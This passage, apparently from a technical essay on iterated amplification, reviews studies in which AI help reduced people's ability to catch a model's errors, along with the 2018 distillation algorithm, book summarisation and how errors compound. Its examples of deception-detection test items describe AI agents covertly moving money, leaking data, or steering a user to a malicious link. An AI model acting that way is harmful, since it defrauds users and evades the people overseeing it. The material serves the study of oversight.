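Basic amplification doesn't use a chooser, since it trains on the aided person's answer even when the assistant had a better one. The relevant measure is therefore the opportunity minus the risk, calculated from the aided person's answers, which equals the aided person's accuracy minus the model's. For the unaided people in the table, this difference was −2.8 points. The aided person's answers are worth training on only if help makes the difference positive.

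The opportunity also needs a comparison with chance. On a test with only yes/no questions, somebody flipping a coin would be right on half of the model's errors. With a model that scores 65.3%, the coin flipper would have an opportunity of 17.4% without using any judgement, and a perfect chooser between the two would reach 82.7%. Shi and colleagues used a mixture of formats, so their 12.7% isn't directly comparable, but part of it must also be luck.

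There is better evidence that people add something. If people's errors were unrelated to the model's, people would have been right on 62.5% of the items the model missed, which would make the opportunity 21.7%. The real opportunity is lower because hard items tend to be hard for both. But Sonnet's right and wrong answers correlated more strongly with Gemini's (0.60) than a model's did with people's (0.41). On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, despite being less accurate than Gemini overall.

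The last measure is people's accuracy, calculated separately for the items the model got right and the items it got wrong. In the table, accuracy is 49.8 out of 65.3 (about 76%) on the first group and 12.7 out of 34.7 (about 37%) on the second. The second figure is more important to track once people start getting help from that model, because those are the items on which their judgement can correct it.

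### What help did to people's corrections

Shi and colleagues measured this on 3,957 items from eight datasets. For some items, raters judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse. Other items covered facts, reasoning, cultural knowledge, bias, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers considered more than forty datasets and often rejected one because models already did too well on it for people to add anything. They recruited 416 raters online. Three people judged each item in each of three conditions (no help and two kinds of help), and the most common answer counted as the group's.

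One kind of help showed the rater up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument. The rater could not see which answer the model favoured or how confident it was. The other kind was subtask delegation, in which Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. The model then combined all the answers into a final answer for the rater to review.

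| Help | Accuracy on all items | On items the model got wrong | On items the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidates (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Subtask delegation (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but on items the model got wrong, people with help were right about 21% of the time, compared with about 36% for people without it. Gains on the items the model got right nearly offset this loss. With Sonnet's candidates, people gained 7.3 points on the 65.3% of items the model got right, which raised overall accuracy by about 4.8 points, and lost 16.1 points on the other 34.7%, which lowered it by about 5.6.

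The opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, so even a perfect chooser would score 72.4%, down from 78.0%. People with Sonnet's candidates also scored 3.6 points below Sonnet alone. Subtask delegation scored about one point above Gemini alone, a small gain for the extra human work.

Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong, and one of the deception items shows what it can look like. A user asked which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend", and the AI picked one that assumed the user was male. When asked directly about the user's gender, the AI replied that it had no information. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet, the assistant, gave "not deceptive" a confidence of 95%, on the grounds that the reply was truthful, and listed the correct reading as an alternative. Two of the three raters who saw both options chose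 "not deceptive".

Listing the correct answer seldom helped elsewhere either. When Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one deception dataset and 16% on the preference items. Hiding the ranking didn't prevent this, perhaps because the argument for the top candidate was more persuasive.

Subtask delegation can also steer people towards the AI's answer. In one item, raters chose between two replies to a user worried about the effect of streaming on writers. Gemini's subtasks included which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and Gemini had already answered both in favour of the same reply. All three aided raters accepted its conclusion, although all three unaided raters had picked the other reply, as had the original user. The subtasks mostly repeated one preference, though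 listing them as steps made them look like careful reasoning. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were reviewing its work more than contributing their own.

The effects also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by over 30 points on the bias dataset. Sonnet's candidates lowered it by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions, partly because the assistants could not search the web, while the model whose accuracy the researchers measured could. People were therefore getting advice from a weaker version of that model.

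Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational, so they don't establish that the help caused the differences. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. On the robot plans, for instance, 11 people supplied all the unaided judgements and 43 supplied those made with subtask delegation. A few unusually careful people in the smaller group could make the help look harmful. Still, the drop on the model's errors is large and appears with two methods and two models, so it would be unwise to assume that it came from chance differences in who was recruited.

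### Two suggestions, or a list of subtasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the problem in an earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which tested people on a wider range of subjects with GPT-5-mini as the assistant. At the start, the model scored 68.9% and the people 49.9%. The researchers therefore tested their two kinds of help only on the items where the model was least confident, because they expected people to have the best chance of adding something there. They fitted their methods on part of this set and reported results for the remaining 122 items.

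The first kind of help showed people the model's two most likely answers with an explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. The gain came mostly from people adopting correct suggestions. About two thirds of it came from the 46 items the model got right, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 items the model got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

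The result looks even weaker when each item is decided by a majority vote of the people who judged it. Unaided people then got 43 of the 122 right, and people with suggestions got 47, one more than the model.

Shi and colleagues found that people got worse at catching the model's errors, but Xu and colleagues did not. Before getting help, though, Xu's participants were right on only 19.3% of the items the model got wrong, so their accuracy had less room to fall. In both studies, the model helped people much more when it was right than when it was wrong.

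The second kind of help was subtask delegation. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, people answered those it was unsure of, and GPT-5-mini wrote the final answer. This is some way from the delegation in amplification, where the person does both the splitting and the final weighing. The results depended heavily on the kind of question:

| Questions | Items | Unaided people right | With subtask delegation | Model alone |
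|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual search | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Reading comprehension | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Deception detection | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |

The method works best on the factual questions, which often ask for something like a politician who took up a post in the year that two other events happened. Each event is a separate lookup, people can search for the ones the model can't answer, and the answers can then be combined. On the reading task, participants did better than unaided people mainly because the model had done the work. It passed only 0.5% of the subtasks on to people, and the final score was the same as the model's own.

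The method got every item wrong on deception detection, where the task was to judge whether the AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor chatted about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this into ten subtasks about gardening, such as how to remove weeds and keep cats away. In another, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks covered spreadsheet columns and payment checks. In both cases, the model divided up the conversation's topic and left out the question of whether the AI was acting suspiciously. The gardening answers could therefore all be correct without showing whether the tutor was dishonest.

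The failure would be easy to miss in an average over all tasks, and it affects the kind of human judgement that matters most for AI safety. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to write subtasks about the AI's behaviour, or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. The second idea seems safer because it doesn't rely on the model to identify every part of the question that matters. The samples are tiny, so the exact scores mean little, but the explanation for the failure comes from reading the subtasks and doesn't depend on the scores.

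### Evidence without a verdict

AI assistance has helped people judge better in at least one realistic case. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied fact-checking at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences from real answers by the company's Gemini models. They built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time.

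The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. If no more than 62% of the usable runs agreed, they sent the sentence to people. On the 280 sentences sent to people, the fact-checker scored 60.5% and people scored 71.3%. Using people's answers for those and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it did well on these same sentences, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but a range of other cut-offs also beat the fact-checker alone.

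They then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing people the fact-checker's explanation, verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much. Showing only search results and selected quotations worked better, helping people when the fact-checker was right without hurting them when it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3%. That is about 38 more correct sentences than with unaided people, all among the 280 that people judged.

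When a model supplies quotations instead of a verdict, a person has something to check, not mostly something to agree with. The model can still mislead by leaving some quotations out. Quotations are also unusually well suited to fact-checking, because a single good source can settle a claim. Nobody has shown that they work as well for judging whether a long plan is wise.

As raters gained experience, even the evidence stopped helping, and help that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity, where a person and a model together do better than either alone, changes over time. This is a problem for amplification, because the people who supply the training data will get a lot of practice.

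### Confirmation bias

People who distrust a verdict could look for evidence themselves, and Recchia and colleagues tested whether this protects them. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first gave their own estimate, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and did about 20 minutes of online research before giving a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

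The people with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so anyone who had copied them would have done at least as well as the average participant did with 20 minutes of research per question. The list may have failed partly because it wasn't very good. Experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's questions were likely to help a non-expert.

Researching a question made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, so someone who checks three of them may come to trust the conclusion even though the error lies in a fourth statement. Paying some participants $15 for every right answer didn't prevent the effect.

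A separate group of ten people did the same task without AI and also scored 73%. Two of them got 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others had among the lowest scores in either group. Ten people are far too few for a firm conclusion, but seeing the answer first may have held some capable people back.

Jain and colleagues' raters did well with evidence alone, whereas these participants saw a verdict first and then looked for evidence. The tasks and models were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that the order matters, but it suggests that showing people the assistant's conclusion before they have formed a view is risky.

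If people have to see a conclusion, it may help to show them the case for the other side too. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed difficult two-choice questions with GPT-3.5, which was right three times out of four. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, a minimal form of debate. They scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. They did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

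People's sense of how well they are doing is a poor guide to how well they judge. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed and tested a display for people checking the work of an AI agent that carries out tasks on the web. The display sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Only 12 people took part, so the estimates are rough, but in a satisfaction survey they would have rated the display a clear improvement.

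### Checks before training begins

A tester should require the following before anyone trains a new assistant on aided judgements.

1. Experts settle the answers in advance, and somebody rereads the items where the aided people did surprisingly badly. In one of Shi and colleagues' items, raters appeared to have followed the model into an error by calling an AI agent suspicious. The transcript showed that the agent really had leaked data. The answer key seems to have recorded whether the agent's sabotage succeeded, which is a different question.

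2. The test compares the aided person with the person alone, the assistant alone, and a person who simply sees the assistant's answer and its argument. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a more elaborate method had beaten that last option with human judges and a leading model. The tester assigns people to conditions at random and runs all the conditions over the same period.

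3. Every condition has the same number of people per item. Shi and colleagues initially had about seven answers per question from unaided people on one dataset and about three from aided people. A vote among seven is usually more accurate than a vote among three, and this alone made the help look harmful.

4. The scoring treats every condition alike. On another dataset, the scoring program silently threw out 25.8% of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but only 0.08% of those given with subtask delegation. That accounted for most of the method's apparent advantage. The order of the options matters too: Xu and colleagues found that the right answer to every graduate-level science question was the first option, and people chose it unusually often.

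5. The results include accuracy on the items the assistant got wrong, and there are enough of those items to detect a fall. To have a four in five chance of detecting a drop from 36% to 21%, a tester needs about 140 such items in each condition, or about 400 items in total if the assistant is right 65% of the time. A drop of five points takes about ten times as many. These figures assume a separate sample of items for each condition, and using the same items throughout can reduce them.

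6. The items include mistakes that the assistant makes confidently. Testing only where it is unsure leaves these out, and its confidence may be no guide to whether it is right. On Xu and colleagues' deception items, none of the 39 confidence measures they tried could separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones much better than chance.

7. The tester reports each kind of task separately and reads a sample of the subtasks or critiques to see whether they address the question. A method that fails on deception shouldn't pass because it does well on trivia.

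8. The same people take the test again after several weeks of practice, with new items.

9. The aided person beats the better of the person and the assistant by more than the margin of error. Greater speed or confidence doesn't count towards this. If overall accuracy goes up but people catch fewer of the assistant's mistakes, the tester should ask for a different form of help and test again.

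## Training the next assistant and repeating the round

An aided person who passes these tests can give good judgements, but not many. Each judgement may take the person, H, several exchanges with the assistant, X, and a network can need millions of examples to learn a task. The 2018 algorithm therefore trains a second model, H', to imitate what H does when working with X. H' then answers questions in H's place, and H only has to supply enough examples to keep the imitation accurate.

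### The 2018 algorithm

Christiano and colleagues run four processes at the same time:

1. The system draws a question Q from the training set. H asks a subquestion, a copy of X answers it, and this repeats a fixed number of times, k. H then gives a final answer A. The system stores the whole exchange: (Q, Q1, A1, ..., Qk, Ak, A).
2. H' trains on these transcripts to predict H's moves, meaning each subquestion and the final answer.
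3. The system draws many more questions, and H' answers them with copies of X, written Amplify^H'(X). This time it keeps only each question and its final answer.
4. X trains on those pairs until it can give the final answer directly.

H' has much less to learn than X does. In the transit example, X has to learn what tunnels cost and how many people will ride a new line, while H' only has to learn that H would ask about usefulness, cost and risk, and how H would weigh the replies. A fairly small number of H's transcripts can therefore support a much larger number of training pairs for X.

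H' needs to be updated throughout training because H's moves depend on X's subanswers, which change as X learns. Early in training the subanswers are close to random. If a copy of X estimates that a tunnel will cost nine dollars, H ignores the figure, and H' learns to ignore cost estimates. Later the estimates become reliable and H uses them. If H' had stopped training early, it would still ignore them, and X would learn to compare transit designs without considering cost. Training H' on new transcripts made with the current X prevents this.

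X also trains on answers it helped produce, so a sudden change in X could disturb its own training data. Christiano and colleagues therefore took the subanswers from a running average of X over about 1,000 training batches. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable without slowing it much.

### One example by hand

The simplest of the 2018 tasks shows how X's abilities grow. A permutation is a rearrangement, such as people changing seats. Suppose eight people sit in numbered seats, and every time a bell rings they all move according to this table:

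| From seat | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To seat | 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

If σ(x) is the seat that someone in seat x moves to after one bell, then the person who starts in seat 1 is in seat σ^13(1) after 13 bells, where σ^13 is the permutation σ applied 13 times.

H can look up a single move and always gets the right answer. For anything longer, H halves the number of bells, and adds one extra move if the number is odd:

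σ^13(x) = σ(σ^6(σ^6(x)))

σ^6(x) = σ^3(σ^3(x))

σ^3(x) = σ(σ(σ(x)))

If training worked perfectly in every round, X would progress like this:

| Round | How H gets an answer | What X can answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three bells from seat 1: H looks up 1 → 4 → 2 → 7 | 2 or 3 bells |
| 2 | Six bells from seat 1: X answers 7 for the first three bells and 3 for the next three | Up to 7 bells |
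| 3 | Thirteen bells from seat 1: X answers 3 for the first six and 5 for the next six, then H looks up 5 → 8 | Up to 15 bells |
| 4 | Two questions to X, and a look-up if the number is odd | Up to 31 bells |
| 5 | The same | Up to 63 bells |

The person ends up in seat 8. H needed two questions and one look-up, whereas splitting the problem completely would have taken 13 look-ups. With 63 bells, splitting it completely takes 63 look-ups, but in round five H still needs only two questions and one look-up. The final answer depends on both of X's subanswers being right, so accuracy in the experiments was slightly lower for longer sequences.

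This permutation also returns everyone to their own seat after eight bells, so 13 bells have the same effect as five. H's method never uses that fact, but X could learn such a shortcut.

The real experiments drew long and short questions together instead of in separate rounds, so many early answers to the long ones were wrong. X trained on each pair about ten times before the system discarded it, and better answers gradually replaced bad ones.

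### What the toy experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tried five tasks of this kind. A hand-written program played H, and they counted how often they had to call it.

| Task | What X has to answer | How the program splits the question | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where something ends up after up to 63 moves | Halves the number of moves | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable defined by other variables | Looks up the definition and asks for the values it uses | 6,000 |
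| Union find | The label of the group that a point belongs to | Finds a point nearer the labelled one and asks for its label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | Finds the first step and asks for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over every input that fits a pattern with blanks | Fills one blank with 0, then with 1, and adds the results | 10,000 |

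They compared X with a model trained on correct answers by ordinary supervised learning. X became nearly as accurate and needed only modestly more training steps. The supervised model required tens of millions of labelled examples. If each call to the program took a person one minute, the most demanding task would take 400 hours. At a minute each, twenty million labels would take more than 330,000 hours, and no person could supply labels for hard questions.

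Using fewer labels required more computation. Producing each training pair required running both X and H' three to ten times. X then trained on each pair about ten times, so producing a pair took about as much computation as learning from it, and the total roughly doubled. A second machine produced the pairs during training, so the extra computation didn't make the process take longer.

The problems started with eight elements and grew to 64. The system made them harder whenever X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data. This rule doesn't depend on the correct answers, so a developer could apply it to questions that nobody can mark. But it would also move X on to harder problems if X had learned a mistake from that data.

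These experiments show that the loop can be stable and that X can learn a task when given only a way of splitting it. They show very little about people, because the program always split questions correctly, never got tired, and had no value judgements to make. In some tasks it returned a question mark when the subanswers didn't fit together, whereas a person might well accept them. H' also only had to imitate a short, consistent rule. Christiano and colleagues expected a realistic H' to need far more examples and perhaps a high-quality language model, which was hard to get in 2018 but is now easy to get.

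The tasks were narrow, too. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller note in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2019) that each task had its own fresh model and that each problem broke down into smaller problems of the same kind. A question about a transit system, by contrast, breaks down into questions about engineering, money and fairness, and one assistant would have to learn to answer them all.

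### Whole books, with people judging

The closest real-world successor is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI project on summarising novels. A model summarised passages of each book, then summarised groups of about ten to thirteen of those summaries, and so on up to a single summary of the book. At each level, people wrote summaries themselves or chose the better of two written by the model. They worked from the passages or summaries one level below, so they could judge a summary of a long stretch of the book without reading that stretch. Collecting the same data from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

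For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote summaries, and rated the model's. Over 5% of the summaries by the best 175-billion-parameter model scored 6 out of 7, as did some human summaries. The model's average score was still well below the human average, and many of its summaries read like lists of events. Some mistakes came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model reported a request for her hand in marriage. Raters compared each summary only with the text the model had received, so anyone rating a higher-level summary based on this one would have had no reason to object.

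The 2018 experiments ran the full amplification loop without people. Wu and colleagues used judgements from real people, with no H', but left out parts of the loop. A fixed program divided the books, so nobody had to decide which subquestions to ask. The researchers also didn't train a model to go straight from a book to its summary. Such a model would have saved little, because their models could read only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time and most of the computation went on the lowest level.

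### Copying answers or learning a reward

The system's designers must decide what X should learn from the aided person. X can imitate the person's answers, as in the toy tasks. Alternatively, the person can compare two of X's answers, and a reward model can learn to predict the choice. X then trains by reinforcement learning to score well with the reward model. Christiano and colleagues used imitation but suspected that many important applications would need a learned reward. Delegation suits imitation because it ends in an answer that X can copy. Critique and debate tend to end in a verdict on somebody else's answer, which suits reward learning better.

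The book project provides rare evidence of how much human work it takes to train a model with written examples or with comparisons. On summaries of single passages, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 written examples and about 5,000 comparisons did roughly as well as one trained on 10,000 written examples. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat a model trained on 20,000 written examples. People made comparisons three times as fast as they wrote summaries, so the 10,000 of each took about as long as 13,300 written examples. A sensible plan is to begin with written examples and switch to comparisons once the model is reasonably good. However, these results come from the easiest level of the task, and Wu and colleagues found reinforcement learning difficult at the higher levels.

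Imitation limits what X can learn in one round to roughly what the aided person can produce. Further progress must come from the next round, when the person has a better assistant. With a learned reward, X can find answers that the aided person would rate highly but could never have written. Some will be better than anything the person would have thought of, and others will be rated highly only because of a weakness in the person's judgement. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point and by asking raters how good each summary was for its length, so that longer summaries wouldn't win automatically.

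Hubinger finds imitation attractive because its ideal limit, HCH, consists entirely of people. If that held in practice, only people whom the developers had chosen and instructed would be trying to find persuasive or effective answers. He also says imitation could go wrong if a model optimized for the later effects of its answers. It might make them simpler and less useful, because the person reading them would then be easier to predict.

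### Choosing the questions

The training set has to cover every kind of subquestion H will ask. If it contained only 13-bell questions, X would never learn to answer the six-bell ones, and H would get no useful help.

Each kind of question has to appear often enough in training. If the 2018 system had picked the number of bells evenly from 2 to 63, only 3% of questions would have been about two or three bells, on which everything else depends, and 52% would have been about 32 or more. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by choosing the range first (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 or 32–63), so that each range made up 20% of the questions. Wu and colleagues had the opposite problem. Roughly nine tenths of the summaries in a book's tree are of single passages, so the higher levels would hardly have appeared if every summary had been equally likely to be picked. In the last phase of the project, they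 therefore picked a level at random before picking a summary from it.

A real H will also ask subquestions that the designer didn't expect. The designer can log the subquestions that H and H' ask, look for kinds that the training set lacks, and add them. This has to continue throughout training, because H will ask for larger pieces of work as X improves.

The order of training matters when one answer becomes the input to another. After each round, the book model wrote different passage summaries, so the next level up received text unlike its training data. Wu and colleagues didn't measure this effect, but they generally found that more training on passages led to better summaries one level up. They therefore trained the model first on passages from the start of each book, then added the summary that combined them, and moved on to the rest of the tree when the results looked good enough.

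Models trained only on this opening part did about as well on whole books as models trained on every part. The training set can therefore leave out some questions if they closely resemble the ones it includes. Every task in the book project turned a text into a shorter text. The subquestions about a transit system have much less in common, and learning to estimate maintenance costs is unlikely to teach X whose needs should count.

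### Starting again or carrying on

Each round can either continue training the latest X or train the original base model on the newest data. The toy experiments used the same X throughout, which was necessary because all four processes ran at the same time. Continuing takes less compute, and X keeps abilities that it wouldn't learn from the latest data alone.

It may also keep unwanted traits. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (an idempotent step changes nothing further when repeated), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches, repeatedly training models on their own outputs with no aided person. When they restarted from the initial model, only the dataset carried information from one cycle to the next, and under one training method that mostly stopped unwanted traits from growing. Restarting also suits amplification because people can inspect a dataset much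 more easily than a network's weights, and because it creates a natural pause between rounds for repeating the tests of the aided person. But the model then has to relearn everything from the dataset, including how to answer the easy questions from the first round.

The designer also has to decide what to do with old data. The 2018 system discarded its training pairs after about ten uses, which made sense because it could easily produce better answers with a better X. The book project kept every human example and comparison. People had spent time on those, and a judgement that one summary is better than another doesn't become wrong when the model improves. If the designer restarts X each round, it is probably best to keep the old questions but have the aided person, or H', answer them again with the latest assistant.

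### Handing the person's role to a model

In the 2018 algorithm, H supplies transcripts and H' produces all of X's training pairs, so X never trains directly on H's answers. Other arrangements keep H more involved. Hubinger mentions letting the model play H's part for a fixed share of questions, or more often when it is confident. He uses the same model as both X and H', as do Evans and colleagues in their basic account. A separate H' is easier to test, because a developer can give H and H' the same subanswers and compare what each concludes.

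The final weighing is the riskiest part to hand over, because any bias in how H' weighs the subanswers goes straight into X's training pairs. Sending H only the questions H' is unsure about won't reliably catch this bias, since confidence can be a poor guide to errors, as it was on Xu and colleagues' deception items. H should therefore also check some questions picked at random. If H' disagrees with H on 2% of questions, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten disagreements, enough to reveal the problem and perhaps a pattern in it.

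H also changes over time. Shi and colleagues criticise standard methods of deciding when to pass a question to a person, because these treat the person's skill as fixed even though help and practice both change it. H' can also be out of date, since it may be imitating how H worked last month. Updating H' does not always improve it. If H has started to accept X's subanswers too readily, new transcripts will teach H' to do the same. Before adding them, it makes sense to check whether H still catches as many of X's errors as before.

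### When one quick answer isn't enough

Distillation can fail even when the aided person is always right. Evans and colleagues give the example of multiplication. A person can work out 384 × 19 by splitting it into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, splitting those again, and adding up the results. But a small neural network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one step, even from correct answers. Training on its own earlier answers will generally make the task harder.

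A single call usually can't reproduce the work of an exponentially growing tree of calls. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, gives some grounds for optimism because its network plays Go and chess impressively, though not perfectly, without search. It plays much better with search. Evans and colleagues similarly recommend that the system use X's quick answer when it is reliable and otherwise take the slower route of splitting the question and combining the answers to its parts. The system therefore still needs the machinery for amplification after X has been trained.

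### Training loops that borrow the name

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes the original scheme as training each new system on the user's best guess instead of the correct answer. Some recent training methods go by the same name but have no such user in the loop.

Deep Cogito, a company in San Francisco, said in April 2025 that it had trained its models with iterated distillation and amplification. *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes amplification as using more computation on an answer, for example by reasoning step by step, checking the result, or sampling several attempts. Distillation then trains the model to do as well with less computation. Three months later the company applied the approach to models with up to 671 billion parameters. The company's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) reports that the largest one matched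 a recent version of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 with chains of reasoning 60% shorter. This is useful evidence that large language models can learn from the results of slow reasoning, which amplification also requires.

But someone or something has to decide which answers are better. A program can often do this in mathematics or coding. Deep Cogito also uses the method on tasks without checkable answers, and its announcements don't explain who or what judges those answers. The company's costs include some human-made data, but neither announcement mentions people judging answers with a model's help. Outsiders can't easily find out more. For a later release, Cogito v2.1, the European Open Source AI Index (2026) found no training code, peer-reviewed paper or datasheet describing the data.

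Deep Cogito says a main advantage of its approach is that the overseer's intelligence does not limit the model's. Amplification was meant to remove the same limit by improving the overseer's judgement.

Jha, Paudel and colleagues (2026) use a "distillation and amplification" pipeline in *SAGE-32B* to train a model that works with software tools. They start with five million examples from a stronger teacher model, DeepSeek. When their model fails at a task, the teacher writes a critique and a corrected version for it to learn from. Later, the model earns a reward if its code runs and does what the user intended. The teacher stays the same from round to round, so the model is catching up with a fixed target.

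*D-CORE* (2026) describes a related method that needs no stronger teacher, though it doesn't use the name. A model splits up tasks that involve tools, solves the parts, and trains on the combined reasoning. However, it sees a reference solution when it splits each task, and this was the most important factor in splitting tasks well. The standard for a good answer therefore comes from existing solutions.

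| System | How it gets better answers to learn from | What decides that an answer is good |
|---|---|---|
| Toy tasks, 2018 | A program splits the question and X answers the parts | The program's rules |
| Book summaries, 2021 | A model summarises the parts for a person | People, who write and compare summaries |
| Cogito, 2025 | The model reasons for longer, checks its work or samples several answers | Unexplained for tasks without checkable answers |
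| SAGE-32B, 2026 | A teacher model corrects failed attempts | The teacher, then whether the code works |
| D-CORE, 2026 | The model splits the task and solves the parts | Reference solutions |

These methods may work very well for tasks with a checkable result or a capable teacher. They can't replace the aided person on a question such as which transit design is better, because somebody has to decide how much a quiet street is worth. But a developer can combine them with amplification. For example, X could learn to estimate construction costs from the records of finished projects, without human judgement, and learn from H how to weigh those costs against everything else.

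## How errors grow from round to round

Suppose the assistant, X, gives a bad answer to 1% of questions, and the person, H, needs ten of its answers to settle a larger question. If one bad answer spoils the result, H succeeds only when all ten are good, which happens 0.99^10, or 90.4%, of the time. H therefore fails on 9.6% of questions, even with X's help. Distillation then trains a new X on those results. If the new X also fails on 9.6% of questions, and H again needs ten of its answers, H's failure rate rises to 63%. After a third round, only about one result in 23,000 is good.

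In general, if one call fails with probability ε, each round uses n calls, and there are r rounds, the failure rate is

1 − (1 − ε)^(n^r).

The exponent n^r is the number of original calls behind a single answer. With n = 10, that is ten calls after one round, a hundred after two and a thousand after three. Amplification gets its power from this growth, but every extra call is another chance to go wrong. Ten rounds with three subquestions each stood in for 88,573 copies of H. For that system to fail no more than 10% of the time, each copy could fail at most about once in 840,000 attempts.

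Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, do the calculation in reverse. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can take before its chance of a flawless run drops to s is

L = ln(s) / ln(p).

With s at 50%, a model that is 99% accurate per step can complete 69 steps, one that is 99.9% accurate can complete 693, and one that is 99.99% accurate can complete 6,931. Sinha and colleagues find this encouraging, because gains that look tiny on short tests let a model complete much longer tasks. For amplification with ten calls a round, making X's errors ten times rarer allows one more round. Similar arithmetic limits nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which oversees a still stronger one, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates success rates for this approach.

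### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation assumes that every call is essential, that nobody corrects any errors, and that the errors are independent. Real processes break all three assumptions, sometimes in ways that help.

H rarely needs every answer. Suppose H can still choose the better transit design when one of the ten subanswers is wrong, so that the aided person fails only when two or more are wrong:

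| X's failure rate | Every answer needed | One wrong answer does no harm | One wrong answer does no harm, worse X |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| After round 1 | 9.6% | 0.43% | 8.6% |
| After round 2 | 63% | 0.08% | 21% |
| After round 3 | 99.996% | 0.003% | 66% |

With this small tolerance, the tipping point is an error rate of about 2.5%, so an X that starts at 1% gets more reliable every round and one that starts at 5% gets less reliable. Two processes with the same design but slightly different assistants can therefore end up with very different error rates, and this may be hard to predict from the first round.

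The tolerance depends on what kind of error X makes. A poor estimate of ticket sales may do no harm if the other nine answers clearly support the opposite conclusion. But a subanswer that persuades H to ignore the other nine can ruin H's answer by itself. The pessimistic first column applies to errors of that kind.

H can also catch errors. When all ten answers are essential, H has to catch and repair 90% of the bad ones to keep the failure rate from rising. If H catches and repairs half, the failure rate is 4.9% after one round, 22% after two and 69% after three. In the trials by Shi and colleagues, people with a model's help were right on only about 21% of the items the model got wrong. That is far below 90%, though the items were whole questions, not subanswers, so the figure doesn't carry over directly.

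If the copies of X always fail together instead of independently, all ten subanswers are bad for 1% of H's questions and good for the rest. The aided person then fails 1% of the time, so the failure rate doesn't grow. When every answer is needed, independent errors are close to the worst case, because no pattern of errors could push the first round's failure rate above 10%. But spare answers don't help when errors coincide, so the failure rate in the table's middle column would stay at 1%. Reliability amplification, which combines several attempts so that the combination fails less often than a single attempt, works only to the extent that errors don't coincide.

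### The person, the split and the training

A wrong answer can come from H, from the way H split the question, or from the training.

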